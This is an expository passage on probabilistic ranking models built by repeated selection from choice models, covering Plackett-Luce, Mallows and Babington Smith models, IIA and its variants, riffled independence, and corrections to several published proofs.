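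Csiszár gives two equivalent definitions of an L-decomposable distribution. In the first, the set of items already placed grows by one at each step, and the chance of each possible next set depends only on the current set, not on earlier ones. The sequence of sets is therefore a Markov chain. In the second, for every k, the order of the top k items is conditionally independent of the order of the rest, given which items are in the top k.

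Some well-known ranking models fail this test. In one, a ranking becomes less likely the more swaps it takes to reach it from the reference ranking abcd, where a swap exchanges any two items. When c and d take the top two places, the rankings cdab and dcba are each two swaps from abcd, while cdba and dcab are each three. So a is more likely to come before b if c comes before d, but b is more likely to come before a if d comes before c. Because the order at the bottom depends on the order at the top, no choice model can produce these ranking probabilities by repeated selection. The Mallows model passes the test because it comes from repeating the Mallows choice rule.

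Csiszár also counts the free parameters of an L-decomposable distribution:

2ⁿ × (n/2 − 1) + 1.

With four items this is 17, whereas an unrestricted distribution over the 24 rankings has 23. The difference of six arises because there are six ways to pick the two items that take the top places, and each adds one condition. For a and b the condition is

P(abcd) × P(badc) = P(abdc) × P(bacd).

With ten items, a distribution over rankings built by repeated choice has 4,097 free parameters, while an unrestricted distribution over rankings has 3,628,799. An unrestricted choice model also has 4,097, because one can recover the choice model from the distribution over rankings it produces when all probabilities are positive. The probability of choosing i from the set T, p(i,T), is the probability that i ranks first among the items in T, given that every item outside T ranks ahead of every item in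 T.

### The Plackett-Luce model

If the choice model is a multinomial logit with weights v, repeated selection gives the Plackett-Luce model:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = v(x₁)/[v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ)] × v(x₂)/[v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)] × … × v(xₙ₋₁)/[v(xₙ₋₁) + v(xₙ)].

As Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*, the choice axiom and the ranking postulate together lead to this family. Econometricians also know it as the rank-order logit or exploded logit. With the weights a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1 used earlier, the six rankings have these probabilities:

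| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| acb | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| bac | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.15 |
| cab | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.15 |
| bca | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| cba | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0.05 |

The ranking bac occurs when b is chosen from all three items, with probability 1/5, and a is then chosen over c, with probability 3/4. Item a comes first with probability 0.60, second with probability 0.30 and last with probability 0.10, so its average position is 1.5. Items b and c each have an average position of 2.25. In every Plackett-Luce model, an item with a larger weight has a better average position. Linglib's *Rank Orderings*, a set of proofs for the proof checker Lean, includes this result and notes that Luce's book does not state it.

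The model is also named after the statistician Robin Plackett. Ragain and Ugander cite a 1968 paper of his for the model, while Marden draws on a later one for its best-known illustration, a horse race. The horses' weights are scaled to add up to one, so each horse's weight is its chance of winning. If Sea Biscuit wins, Mr. Ed's chance of coming second is the chance that he would win a race without Sea Biscuit.

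Marden also describes Silverberg's (1980) illustration. A vase holds an endless supply of coloured balls, say 60% colour a, 20% colour b and 20% colour c. Someone draws balls one at a time, ignores any colour already drawn, and ranks the colours by first appearance. Ignoring the old colours leaves the odds among the new ones unchanged, which is IIA, so the illustration fits a logit but not choice models in general.

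In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), Plackett defined a series of models for the r! possible rankings of r objects and applied them to election data. The simplest is the Plackett-Luce model. Marden explains that the next model allows interactions between first and second place, and each later one allows interactions among more places. The largest has r! − 1 parameters, enough to match any distribution over the rankings exactly.

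### Why the probabilities add up to one

The six probabilities in the table add up to one. Ragain and Ugander prove by induction that the same is true for any choice model and any number of items.

Two items i and j have two possible rankings, with probabilities p(i,{i,j}) and p(j,{i,j}), which add up to one. Now suppose the ranking probabilities add up to one for every set of n − 1 items, and let T contain n items. The probability of a ranking of T that begins with i is p(i,T) times the probability of the ranking of the other n − 1 items. The probabilities of those shorter rankings add up to one by assumption, so the rankings that begin with i have total probability p(i,T). Summing p(i,T) over all i in T gives one.

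The proof assumes only that the choice probabilities for each set add up to one, so it doesn't need IIA, positive probabilities or a random utility model. It also shows that an item's chance of ranking first equals its chance of being chosen from the full set.

The proof applies even to a cyclical choice model. In the earlier cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.75. If each item has probability 1/3 of being chosen when all three are available, repeated selection gives probability 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25 to each of abc, bca and cab, and 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.083, to each of the other three rankings. The six probabilities sum to one, and the distribution has three equal peaks.

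For each k, the probabilities of all top-k lists sum to one, which can be shown by induction on k. A list of length one is a single choice from U, so the total is one when k = 1. A list of length k can be extended with any one of the remaining items, and the choice probabilities of those items sum to one, so its extensions have the same total probability as the list itself. The total therefore stays at one as k increases. Ragain and Ugander's printed definition for top-k lists reverses an inequality sign and removes the wrong items from the choice sets, but their proof uses the correct sets.

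The same step shows that the probability of a top-k list is the total probability of all the full rankings that begin with it, so a single choice model covers lists of every length. In elections where voters can list as many candidates as they like, repeated selection gives the probability of a list once its length is known, but not the probability that a voter stops after three names. Leaving this out does no harm if the decision to stop depends only on the names already listed. But if voters who stop early would have made different later choices from those who carry on, the fitted model describes lower places only for voters who carry on.

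### From ranking data to choice data

Statisticians usually fit such models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Under repeated selection, the probability of a collection of independent rankings is the product of all their choice probabilities. Its logarithm is

the sum of log p(i,T) over every choice of an item i from a set T that the rankings contain.

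This is also the log likelihood of the same choices treated as ordinary choice data. A program that fits the choice model can therefore fit the ranking model without changes. Seshadri and colleagues note that ℓ rankings of n items become ℓ(n − 1) choices, so 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi become 45,000 choices.

Suppose 100 people rank a, b and c in exactly the proportions of the table above. Their rankings contain 200 choices:

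| Choice set | Number of choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 100 | a 60, b 20, c 20 |
| b, c | 60 | b 30, c 30 |
| a, c | 20 | a 15, c 5 |
| a, b | 20 | a 15, b 5 |

If the choice model is unrestricted, the maximum likelihood estimates are the shares in each row. A logit with weights 3, 1 and 1 matches all four rows.

The choices in a ranking are independent only once their choice sets are given. As Seshadri and colleagues stress, the item ranked first cannot take any later place. The earlier choices also determine which sets come up, so some sets appear more often than others. In the example, the pair {b, c} appears three times as often as either other pair because a usually goes first. There is soon too little data to fit an unrestricted model. Ten items have 252 subsets of size five, and each full ranking includes a choice from only one of them, so even 5,000 rankings average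 only about 20 choices per subset.

Rankings provide the variety of choice sets that the context-dependent model needs, since a full ranking of n items includes one choice from a set of each size from n down to two. Seshadri and colleagues combine that model with repeated selection and call the result contextual repeated selection. Standard methods can maximize its log likelihood efficiently, as they can for the Plackett-Luce model.

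Reducing a ranking to repeated choices does not make a difficult choice model easy to fit. Fitting the Mallows model still requires finding the best reference ranking, which Ragain and Ugander note is NP-hard with as few as four observed rankings, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### What goes wrong with pairs

An analyst could instead break each ranking into all its pairs, so that abc becomes three choices: a over b, a over c and b over c. With weights 3, 1 and 1, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the product is 0.281. But the products for all six rankings add to only 0.8125. The missing 0.1875 is the chance that three independent choices form a cycle, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, which corresponds to no ranking.

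Dividing each product by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again. The total is known as the normalising constant, and it changes with the pairwise probabilities:

| Pairwise probabilities for three items | Normalising constant |
|---|---|
| Choices always follow one fixed order | 1 |
| Weights 3, 1 and 1 | 0.8125 |
| Every pair splits evenly | 0.75 |
| A cycle in which each item beats the next with probability 0.75 | 0.5625 |

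Ragain and Ugander use the first and third cases to prove that the constant varies between models whenever there are more than two items. When every pair splits evenly, the constant is n! divided by 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2, or about one in ten million for ten items. If the constant were the same for every model, it would not affect which parameters fit best, whatever its value. Because it varies, the analyst has to recalculate it for each set of parameters, summing n! products each time.

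The division gives the Babington Smith model. Marden describes it as a procedure in which someone compares every pair independently, reports the ranking if the results are consistent, and otherwise starts again with all the pairs. With weights 3, 1 and 1, the ranking abc has probability 0.281/0.8125, or 0.346, compared with 0.30 in the Plackett-Luce model. Marden warns that the pairwise probabilities used in the procedure differ from those in the finished rankings. In this example, a beats b in a single comparison with probability 0.75 but ranks above b with probability 0.81, because discarding the cycles favours the stronger item.

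Ignoring the constant therefore distorts the fit. Suppose a ranks above b in 75% of observed rankings and above c in 75%, while b and c split evenly. An analyst who maximises the product of pairwise probabilities without the constant will estimate that a beats b with probability 0.75. Under the fitted Babington Smith model, however, a ranks above b in 81% of rankings, not the observed 75%. To match the data, the probability that a beats b in a single contest has to be about 0.70.

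### The uniqueness theorem

Ragain and Ugander also ask which other ways of turning rankings into choices would keep the total at one for every choice model. They consider rules that treat all items alike, so that renaming the items in a ranking renames them in the choices. Filling the positions in any fixed order works, because the induction above doesn't depend on which place each choice fills. For example, a person could start by choosing an item for third place, then choose one for first place from those left, and continue through the other positions. Repeated elimination also works, since it fills the positions from last to first.

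They prove that if the number of items is prime, no other rule of this kind works. They conjecture that the same is true for every number of items and report no counterexample.

The proof uses special choice models to find what must hold for the products of all rankings to sum to one. If every choice is uniform, all rankings have the same product, so the sizes of the choice sets in each ranking must multiply to n!. Next, suppose one item wins whenever it is available and all other choices are uniform. Then the choice sets of the item that wins first must have sizes that multiply to n. If n is prime, that item can have only one choice set, which contains all n items.

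However, the printed proof then applies this last result to every item, although the derivation covers only the first item. This is an error, because repeated selection chooses the second item from n − 1 items, not n. If two items take precedence, one after the other, the same method shows that the sizes of the second item's choice sets must multiply to n − 1. With five items that product is four, so there could be one set of four items or two pairs. The proof gives no valid reason to exclude the pairs, and the argument is complete only for two or three items.

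Proving the theorem for all prime numbers of items would also prove the conjecture, because an exception for any number of items could be extended to a larger prime. For example, if some other rule worked for six items, one could rank seven by choosing the first from all seven and applying that rule to the remaining six, which would be an exception for a prime number. The printed argument proves neither the theorem nor the conjecture. This gap does not show that either is false, and it does not affect the proof that repeated selection gives a total of one.

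## If choices obey IIA, is the order of two items in the ranking independent of the others?

If a ranking comes from repeated selection and the choices obey IIA, the probability that x ranks above y is the same whatever else people rank. Among models of repeated selection, only those that obey IIA have this property.

### Pairwise order independence

Lambrecht named the property "Independence of Alternatives". To keep it apart from IIA, it goes here by the name pairwise order independence. Let P(x above y, T) be the probability that x ranks above y when someone ranks the set T. The condition is

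P(x above y, T) = P(x above y, S)

for any two items x and y and any two sets S and T that contain both. One of these sets is the pair {x, y}, where ranking first and ranking above the other item are the same thing. The common value therefore has to be p(x,{x,y}).

Lambrecht argues that pairwise order independence matches Luce's original intuition about comparing two items more closely than constant odds do. It concerns which of two items is better, whereas IIA restricts only which item is ranked first.

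*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) gives a case where the two clearly differ. It ranks computer algorithms by the best result each has found so far. How often algorithm A beats algorithm B cannot depend on whether anyone also runs algorithm C, but the odds of A against B for first place can. If C does well on the same problems as A, it will take first place from A more often than from B.

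### Why the Plackett-Luce model has the property

Suppose choices follow a logit with weights v. At some step, repeated selection picks either x or y for the first time. Both are still available at that step, so the odds of x against y are v(x) to v(y), whatever else remains. Whichever of the two goes first ranks above the other. Hence

P(x above y, T) = v(x) / [v(x) + v(y)].

In the table of six rankings with weights a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1, item a ranks above b in abc, acb and cab. Their probabilities add up to 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75, which is 3/(3 + 1). Item b ranks above c in abc, bac and bca, and their probabilities add up to 0.50.

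The same result has an algebraic proof that also gives the converse. Under repeated selection with any choice model, x can end up above y in two ways. Either x comes first, or some third item z comes first and x then ranks above y among the rest:

P(x above y, T) = p(x,T) + sum of p(z,T) × P(x above y, T − {z}) over all z in T other than x and y.

Write s for p(x,{x,y}), and suppose that pairwise order independence already holds for all sets smaller than T. Every probability P(x above y, T − {z}) is then s. The p(z,T) add up to 1 − p(x,T) − p(y,T), so

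P(x above y, T) = s + p(x,T) − s × [p(x,T) + p(y,T)].

By the choice axiom, p(x,T) = s × [p(x,T) + p(y,T)], so the last two terms cancel and leave s. The property holds trivially for pairs, so it holds for sets of three, then for sets of four, and so on.

### The order of more than two items

The argument about the first pick works for any subset S. Given that a step picks a member of S, each remaining member i is picked with probability v(i) divided by the total weight of the remaining members of S, regardless of which outside items remain. The order of S within a ranking of T therefore follows a Plackett-Luce model with the original weights.

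As a check, add an item d with weight 5 to the three in the table. Four rankings of the larger set keep a, b and c in that order:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| dabc | 0.150 |
| adbc | 0.107 |
| abdc | 0.036 |
| abcd | 0.007 |

They add up to 0.300, the probability of abc when only a, b and c are ranked.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this result the internal consistency of the Plackett-Luce model and traces it to Hunter's *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004). It matters for data analysis because short lists can arise in two ways. A judge may rank only the items in S, or rank everything and then delete the items outside S. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) calls preference context-independent when both procedures give the same distribution for every S. Under the Plackett-Luce model,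 the analyst doesn't need to know which procedure the judge used, and can leave out items that appear in nobody's list.

Under other models, the two procedures can give quite different probabilities. Take a judge who has a firm order b, c, d, e but no view on where a belongs, and who picks at random among the rankings compatible with that order. Item a can go in any of five positions and is above b only in the first, so it ranks above b with probability 1/5. If the judge ranks only a and b, either order is compatible, and the probability is 1/2. Li and colleagues use this example to show that their model for such judges is context-dependent, and they add that the Mallows model generally is too. With the Mallows rule from earlier, in which each step down the reference ranking halves the weight, a ranks above c with probability 2/3 when only those two are ranked and 16/21, or about 0.76, when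 b is included.

Context-independent preference implies pairwise order independence, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose people rank any two or three items in every order equally often, but rank four items only as abcd or dcba, each with probability 1/2. Then in every set, each item ranks above any other item half the time. But the order bac has probability 1/6 when people rank only those three items, and it never occurs within a ranking of all four.

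### The converse

Now assume that repeated selection has pairwise order independence on every set, and make no assumption about the choice model. The formula derived above still applies, but P(x above y, T) is now s by assumption. Subtracting s from both sides gives

p(x,T) = s × [p(x,T) + p(y,T)].

This is the choice axiom for the pair {x, y} inside T. When the probabilities are positive, it fixes the odds of x against y at s to 1 − s in every set that contains both, which is IIA. The proof doesn't divide by any choice probability, so it also works when some of them are zero. Even then, summing the equations for pairs gives the full choice axiom, by the same steps that earlier derived it from constant odds.

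Yellott gives this step for three items, in a proof about the direction of ranking. So for repeated selection, pairwise order independence and the choice axiom are equivalent. The stronger property of Li and colleagues is equivalent to both, since a model with pairwise order independence must be Plackett-Luce.

Debreu's buses illustrate the converse. Repeated selection from the believable probabilities (0.5 for the car and 0.25 for each bus) puts the car above the blue bus with probability 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 when the traveller ranks only those two. The 0.125 difference equals the amount by which the choice axiom fails for the car and the blue bus.

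The converse fails for rankings that don't come from repeated selection. The earlier traveller ranks both buses above the car on half of all days and below it on the other half. The car is therefore above the blue bus half the time, with or without the red bus, even though the first choices violate IIA. This ranking doesn't come from repeated selection with those choice probabilities, because the blue bus always comes second when the red bus is first, whereas repeated selection would then put the blue bus second only half the time. Li and colleagues note more generally that one can start with any distribution over full rankings and obtain all shorter rankings by deleting items. The order of any two items is then independent of the others by construction, and the result is usually not a Plackett-Luce model.

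The converse also needs the property to hold on every set. With four items, it is not enough for the full ranking to agree with the separate choices between pairs. Suppose every pair splits evenly, each item has probability 1/4 when all four are available, and the choices from three items are these:

| Choice set | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| a, b, d | 1/6 | 1/3 | – | 1/2 |
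| a, c, d | 1/2 | – | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| b, c, d | – | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

These choices violate IIA. In a ranking of all four items, though, each item ranks above each other item with probability 1/2, because the departures from 1/2 in the sets of three cancel. For example, a ranks above b with probability 7/12 in a ranking of {a, b, c} and 5/12 in a ranking of {a, b, d}. A researcher who compared full rankings with paired comparisons would find perfect agreement and could wrongly conclude that IIA holds.

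### When later places follow other rules

IIA restricts only first choices, so it does not determine the order of two items in a ranking unless a further assumption links the later places to those choices. Lambrecht shows this with three items. When people choose from a pair, they choose a over b with probability 2/3, a over c with probability 2/3, and b over c with probability 1/2. When they rank all three, they give only three rankings: abc with probability 0.5, and bac and cab with probability 0.25 each.

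Item a comes first half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the odds of a over either of them for first place are 2 to 1, as they are in the pairs, and IIA holds. But a ranks above b in abc and cab, which have a total probability of 3/4 instead of 2/3. The discrepancy arises because a always comes second when b or c comes first, whereas repeated selection would put it second only two times in three.

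In Lambrecht's example with four items, the rankings wxyz, xywz, yxwz and zxyw each have probability 1/4. Without y, the rankings are wzx, xzw and zwx, each with probability 1/3. In both cases, all the available items are equally likely to come first, and Lambrecht defines the rankings for the remaining sets so that this is true of them too. The odds of choosing one available item over another are therefore always 1 to 1, so IIA holds. Yet removing y cuts the probability that x ranks above z from 3/4 to 1/3.

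Lambrecht adds a condition called order consistency and states that, together with IIA, it implies pairwise order independence. Under order consistency, knowing which item comes first is meant to give no information about how the other items compare. However, the printed formula sets the probability that x comes first and y second equal to the probability that y comes first when x is absent. With only two items, this would give both possible rankings probability one. The left side must instead be the conditional probability that y comes second given that x comes first, which equals p(y, T − {x}).

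This correction is enough for three items but not for four. Suppose that whenever people choose from a set, each item is equally likely to be chosen. They fill the first two places of a four-item ranking this way, but if a is one of the last two items, they always put it third. IIA holds, and so does the corrected condition, which involves only the first two places. But a and b are the last two items with probability 1/6, and a then always ranks above b instead of doing so half the time. This raises the overall probability that a ranks above b from 1/2 to 7/12.

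Lambrecht's proof assumes more than the stated condition. It treats the whole order of the items below the winner as if people had ranked only those items. If order consistency is defined this way, the result is correct, but order consistency is then just repeated selection, in which people choose the first item and then rank the rest as a new set.

For three items, any two of IIA, pairwise order independence and repeated selection imply the third, as Yellott also notes. With four items, the first two no longer imply repeated selection. In one counterexample, each of the twelve rankings that an even number of swaps can produce from abcd has probability 1/12, and shorter rankings are obtained by deleting items. Every item in a set is then equally likely to be chosen, so IIA holds, and pairwise order independence holds by construction. But when a and b take the top two places, only abcd and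 badc can occur. The order of the top two items therefore determines the order of the bottom two, which violates the conditional independence in Csiszár's definition of L-decomposability.

### Average positions from paired comparisons

Pairwise order independence makes it easy to calculate an item's average position. In a ranking of k items, the position of x is k minus the number of items below it. The expected number below it is the sum of the probabilities that x ranks above each of the others. If these probabilities are the same in every set, the pairs supply them all, and Lambrecht's formula follows:

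average position of x = k − (sum of p(x,{x,y}) over all other items y).

For item a in the table, this gives 3 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.5, and for b it gives 3 − 0.25 − 0.50 = 2.25. Both match the averages calculated from the six rankings. In Lambrecht's three-item example, where the property fails, the formula gives an average position of 1.67 for a, but the true average is 1.5.

The calculation is longer for repeated selection with an arbitrary choice model. Linglib's proofs use a recursion in which the average position of a is one plus a weighted sum of its average positions among the items left after each other item is chosen first. With ten items, the recursion can involve all 512 sets that contain a, while Lambrecht's formula uses only nine pairwise probabilities.

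Lambrecht suggests using the formula for the Borda rule, which orders options by their average position in voters' rankings. A government could ask voters to compare policies in pairs instead of collecting full rankings. This relies on voters ordering two policies the same way in a paired question as they would in a long list, which is what pairwise order independence assumes.

The formula holds even without IIA. Lambrecht compares two chess rating systems that treat a player's performance as a random score. The US Chess Federation's formulas correspond to scores that satisfy IIA, while the formulas of FIDE, the international federation, correspond to normally distributed scores, which do not. If a player's score doesn't depend on who else enters the tournament, the order of any two players doesn't either. Pairwise winning chances therefore determine each player's expected final position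 in both systems. IIA's rule for calculating the probability of winning the whole tournament from pairwise chances works only in the American system.

### Deriving the choice axiom from rankings

In work presented in 2020, Bamber and colleagues start with the ranking and derive the choice axiom, which Luce had assumed. Their main assumption is the axiom of Independence from the Past. Under this axiom, if all the items are divided into two groups, S and T, the order within T is independent of the event that the members of S take the top places in a particular order.

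Repeated selection already implies that, once S has taken the top places, the order within S does not affect the order within T. The new axiom adds that the order within T has the same probabilities whether or not S takes the top places. This holds for the vase of coloured balls because each draw is independent. Once the colours in S have taken the top places, the order of the remaining colours has the same probabilities as if the drawing had just begun.

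The axiom leads to constant odds in a few steps. Let t be the probability that i ranks highest among all items other than z. That happens if i comes first overall, or if z comes first and i then leads the rest. By the axiom, knowing that z came first doesn't change t, so

t = p(i,U) + p(z,U) × t, which gives t = p(i,U) / [1 − p(z,U)].

Removing z multiplies every other item's chance of coming first by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. Repeating this step for more items gives the Plackett-Luce model.

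To extend this from rankings of the full set to choices from smaller sets, Bamber and colleagues add a Rational Choice Axiom, under which a person offered a subset chooses the available item that is highest in the full ranking. The two axioms together imply Luce's choice axiom.

The traveller with the two kinds of day satisfies the Rational Choice Axiom but violates Independence from the Past. The car ranks above the blue bus half the time overall, but never when the red bus comes first. A first choice often reveals something about a person's tastes, and whenever it does, Independence from the Past fails. It is therefore a demanding assumption for a population with differing tastes, even though it is not stated in terms of constant odds.

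## If choices obey nested IIA, does the order within the subset ignore what lies outside it?

If a subset S has nested IIA on every choice set, people who rank a larger set by repeated selection will order the members of S with the same probabilities as people who rank S alone. But that order can depend on which places the members take in the full ranking. It is independent of those places only under a further condition, which the Plackett-Luce model usually fails and the Mallows model can meet.

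Ragain and Ugander give the first result as Proposition 6 of *Choosing to Rank*. Someone ranks the full set U by repeated selection, S has nested IIA, and an analyst then deletes every item outside S. According to the proposition, the order x₁, …, xₘ that is left has probability

p(x₁, S) × p(x₂, S − {x₁}) × … × p(xₘ₋₁, {xₘ₋₁, xₘ}).

For example, a nested logit might put a blue bus with weight 3 and a red bus with weight 1 in a nest with λ = 0.5, and a car in its own nest with value 1. The bus nest has value (3 + 1)^0.5 = 2, so the first choice is the blue bus with probability 1/2, the red bus with probability 1/6 and the car with probability 1/3. The blue bus ranks above the red one if it is chosen first, or if the car is chosen first and the blue bus is then chosen over the red one. The probability of this is 1/2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 3/4, the same as when only the buses are available. The proposition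 does not cover the blue bus and the car, which are in different nests. The blue bus is chosen over the car with probability 0.634 when only those two are available, but ranks above it with probability 0.606 when the red bus is included.

### The published definition is too weak

The published definition of nested IIA removes only members of S, and this is not enough for the proposition. Let S be {a, b}, let every pair split evenly, and let the larger choice sets have these probabilities:

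| Choice set | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a, b, d | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 |
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

The definition is met because a and b have the same odds in the full set as in the pair. The choice probabilities in {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} can take any values, because each set contains only one member of S, which makes the equation trivially true.

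Item a can end up above b in three ways:

- a comes first, with probability 0.25.
- c comes first and a then ranks above b, with probability 0.25 × (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 0.125.
- d comes first and a then ranks above b, with probability 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.175.

These add up to 0.55, but a ranks above b with probability 0.5 when people rank only those two. The difference comes from the choice out of {a, b, c}, which the definition doesn't cover. The difference can be much larger. If an item outside the subset is nearly always chosen first and a is always chosen next, a almost always ranks above b, even though people choose a and b equally often when offered only those two.

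The published definition isn't necessary for the conclusion either. Suppose the probabilities in the full set are 0.30 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.25 for each of the outsiders c and d. In {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, let a have probability 0.2, b 0.4 and the outsider 0.4, and in {a, b} let a and b have probability 0.5 each. If an outsider is chosen first, a ranks above b with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Overall, a ranks above b with probability 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as in the pair, even though the odds of a against b in the full set are 3 to 2. With only one item outside S, however, the two versions of nested IIA are the same and the proposition is correct as printed.

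### A proof from the stronger property

The proposition is true if nested IIA holds on every choice set, which Ragain and Ugander assume in their proof. The counterexample above, the proof below and the converse that follows it are not theirs.

Let T be the set of remaining alternatives at any step where all of S is still available. Because nested IIA holds on every choice set, p(i,T) = p(S,T) × p(i,S) for each i in S. If the pick is from S, it is i with probability p(i,S), whichever outsiders are in T. So the first member of S picked is i with probability p(i,S), however many outsiders were picked before it.

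The same reasoning applies to the remaining members. After i leaves, the next member of S to leave is j with probability p(j, S − {i}), again regardless of what has happened outside S. Multiplying these probabilities until no members of S remain gives the formula in Proposition 6. The proof divides only by the probability of a pick that has fallen in S, so it also works when some items have zero probability.

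The proposition does not extend to blocks in a pairwise choice Markov chain, because constant rates between blocks do not guarantee nested IIA. In the earlier chain with all rates to and from c equal to 1, a ranks above b with probability 7/15 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.717 when c is included, compared with 0.75 when only a and b are ranked. The difference of 1/30 equals the amount by which local IIA fails.

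### The converse

Now suppose that Proposition 6's conclusion holds from every starting set, so that when people rank any set T, each order of the members of S in T has the same probability as if people had ranked only those members. Let A = S∩T, and let i be any member of A. In a ranking of T, item i is the highest member of A exactly when either i comes first overall, or some item z outside S comes first and i is the highest member of A in the ranking of T − {z}.

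By assumption, i is the highest member of A with probability p(i,A) in both rankings, since removing z leaves A unchanged. Some outsider comes first with probability 1 − p(A,T), so

p(i,A) = p(i,T) + [1 − p(A,T)] × p(i,A).

Subtracting p(i,A) from both sides and rearranging gives p(i,T) = p(A,T) × p(i,A), which is nested IIA on every choice set. The argument uses only the highest-ranked member of S, so checking that member in every starting set is enough.

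So for rankings built by repeated selection, the stronger property is equivalent to the conclusion of Proposition 6. The earlier equivalence between pairwise order independence and the choice axiom is the special case in which every pair of items serves as S.

Checking only rankings of the full set would not be enough, as the earlier four-item example with cancelling departures from IIA shows.

### Why the places still matter

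Ragain and Ugander also claim that the order within S is independent of the set of positions its members occupy. The Plackett-Luce model, which satisfies full IIA, refutes this. With weights a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1 and S = {a, b}, the six-ranking table gives:

| Places taken by a and b | a before b | b before a | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 to 1 |
| First and third | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 to 1 |
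| Second and third | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 to 1 |

The columns add up to 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1, as Proposition 6 requires. But the order of a and b still depends on the position of c. If a goes first, c has an even chance of beating b for second place. If b goes first, c has to beat a, which it does only a quarter of the time. Finding c in second place therefore makes it more likely that a came before b.

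The printed proof goes wrong when it conditions on all the positions at once. At any single step, knowing that the pick falls in S leaves the odds between the members of S unchanged. Knowing where later picks fall can change those odds, because earlier picks affect later ones. In the example, a and b take the first two places only if the one not picked first then beats c, and a is more likely than b to do that.

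This claim is easy to confuse with Csiszár's condition for repeated selection. The claim fixes the items and concerns the places they take, whereas Csiszár's condition fixes the top k places. Csiszár also studies a mirror image of that condition, in which the items are numbered and, given the places taken by items 1 through k, the order of those items is independent of the order of the rest. The Plackett-Luce model does not generally satisfy the mirror-image condition either.

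### When the order is independent of the places

Under nested IIA on every choice set, the probability of a full ranking is the product of two terms:

P(ranking) = P(order of S when ranked alone) × Q.

Q has one factor for each step. If the pick is a member of S, the factor is p(S∩T,T), the probability that the pick falls in S. If the pick is an outsider z, the factor is p(z,T). For the ranking acb in the Plackett-Luce example, the first term is 3/4 and Q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For bca, which has the same pattern of places, the first term is 1/4 and Q is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Q differs between the two rankings, so the order within S and the places its members take are dependent.

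This suggests a sufficient condition, derived here from the product formula rather than taken from a published theorem. Suppose that S has nested IIA on every choice set and that each outsider's probability p(z,T) depends only on which outsiders remain and how many members of S remain. The probability that the pick falls in S then depends only on these two things as well. So Q is the same for every order of S, and the order of S is independent of the exact places of all the outsiders, and therefore of the set of places that S occupies.

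The two buses can meet this condition even if travellers prefer one to the other. In the nested logit above, the blue bus is a stronger rival to the car than the red bus is. Suppose instead that the bus nest has the value 2 with both buses available and 1 with either bus alone, while the blue bus still has three times the red bus's weight within the nest. Kovach and Tserenjigmid allow this in nested stochastic choice. The first-choice probabilities are the same in the two models, but the odds that the blue bus ranks above the red one are not:

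| Places taken by the buses | Nested logit | Nest value depends only on the number of buses |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2.37 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| First and third | 4.10 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Second and third | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Blocks of neighbours in the Mallows reference ranking also meet the condition. Under the Mallows rule, an outsider's weight depends on how many of the remaining items stand above it in the reference ranking. A block lies entirely above or below any outsider, so it affects the outsider's weight only through the number of its members that remain. The sum of the weights depends only on how many items remain. If the reference ranking is a, b, c, d and the weight halves at each step down, b ranks above c with odds of 2 to 1 wherever a and d end up.

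If all choice probabilities are positive, the condition is also necessary for the order of S to be independent of the exact places of the outsiders. Suppose k members of S are picked first, then some outsiders, and then another outsider z. The outsiders' places determine everything about this sequence except which members of S were picked and in what order. Under independence, those details cannot affect the chance that z comes next, so p(z,T) can depend on S only through the number of its members that remain. Similarly, if the next pick is from S, the odds among its remaining members cannot depend on which outsiders have been picked. The odds must therefore be the same as when no outsiders remain, which is nested IIA on every choice set.

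Unless S is a single item or the full set, a Plackett-Luce model meets the condition only if all members of S have the same weight. If the weights differ, an outsider's chance of beating the last remaining member of S depends on which member that is.

### Riffled independence

Huang and Guestrin (2010), in *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings*, require a stronger condition than independence between the order of S and the places its items take. They divide the items into two groups, A and B, and compare a ranking to a riffle shuffle, in which someone cuts a deck of cards in two and interleaves the halves, keeping the cards from each half in their original order. For example, someone could rank vegetables and fruits separately, then interleave the two lists.

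The groups are riffle independent if the probability of every ranking factors as

P(ranking) = m(interleaving) × f(order within A) × g(order within B).

The interleaving records which group takes each place in the ranking, for example vegetable, fruit, fruit, vegetable. Riffled independence means that the interleaving, the order within the first group and the order within the second are mutually independent.

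Ordinary independence between the places of the vegetables and those of the fruits would be too strong. Huang and Guestrin point out that, because two items cannot share a place, each group would have to occupy the same set of places in every ranking. Pérez (2026), in *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings*, handles this problem by recording each item's place relative to a chosen set of other items. Every combination of these relative places is possible exactly when the links from each item to its chosen set form no cycle. In that case, Pérez can use ordinary conditional independence, and obtains riffled independence as a special case.

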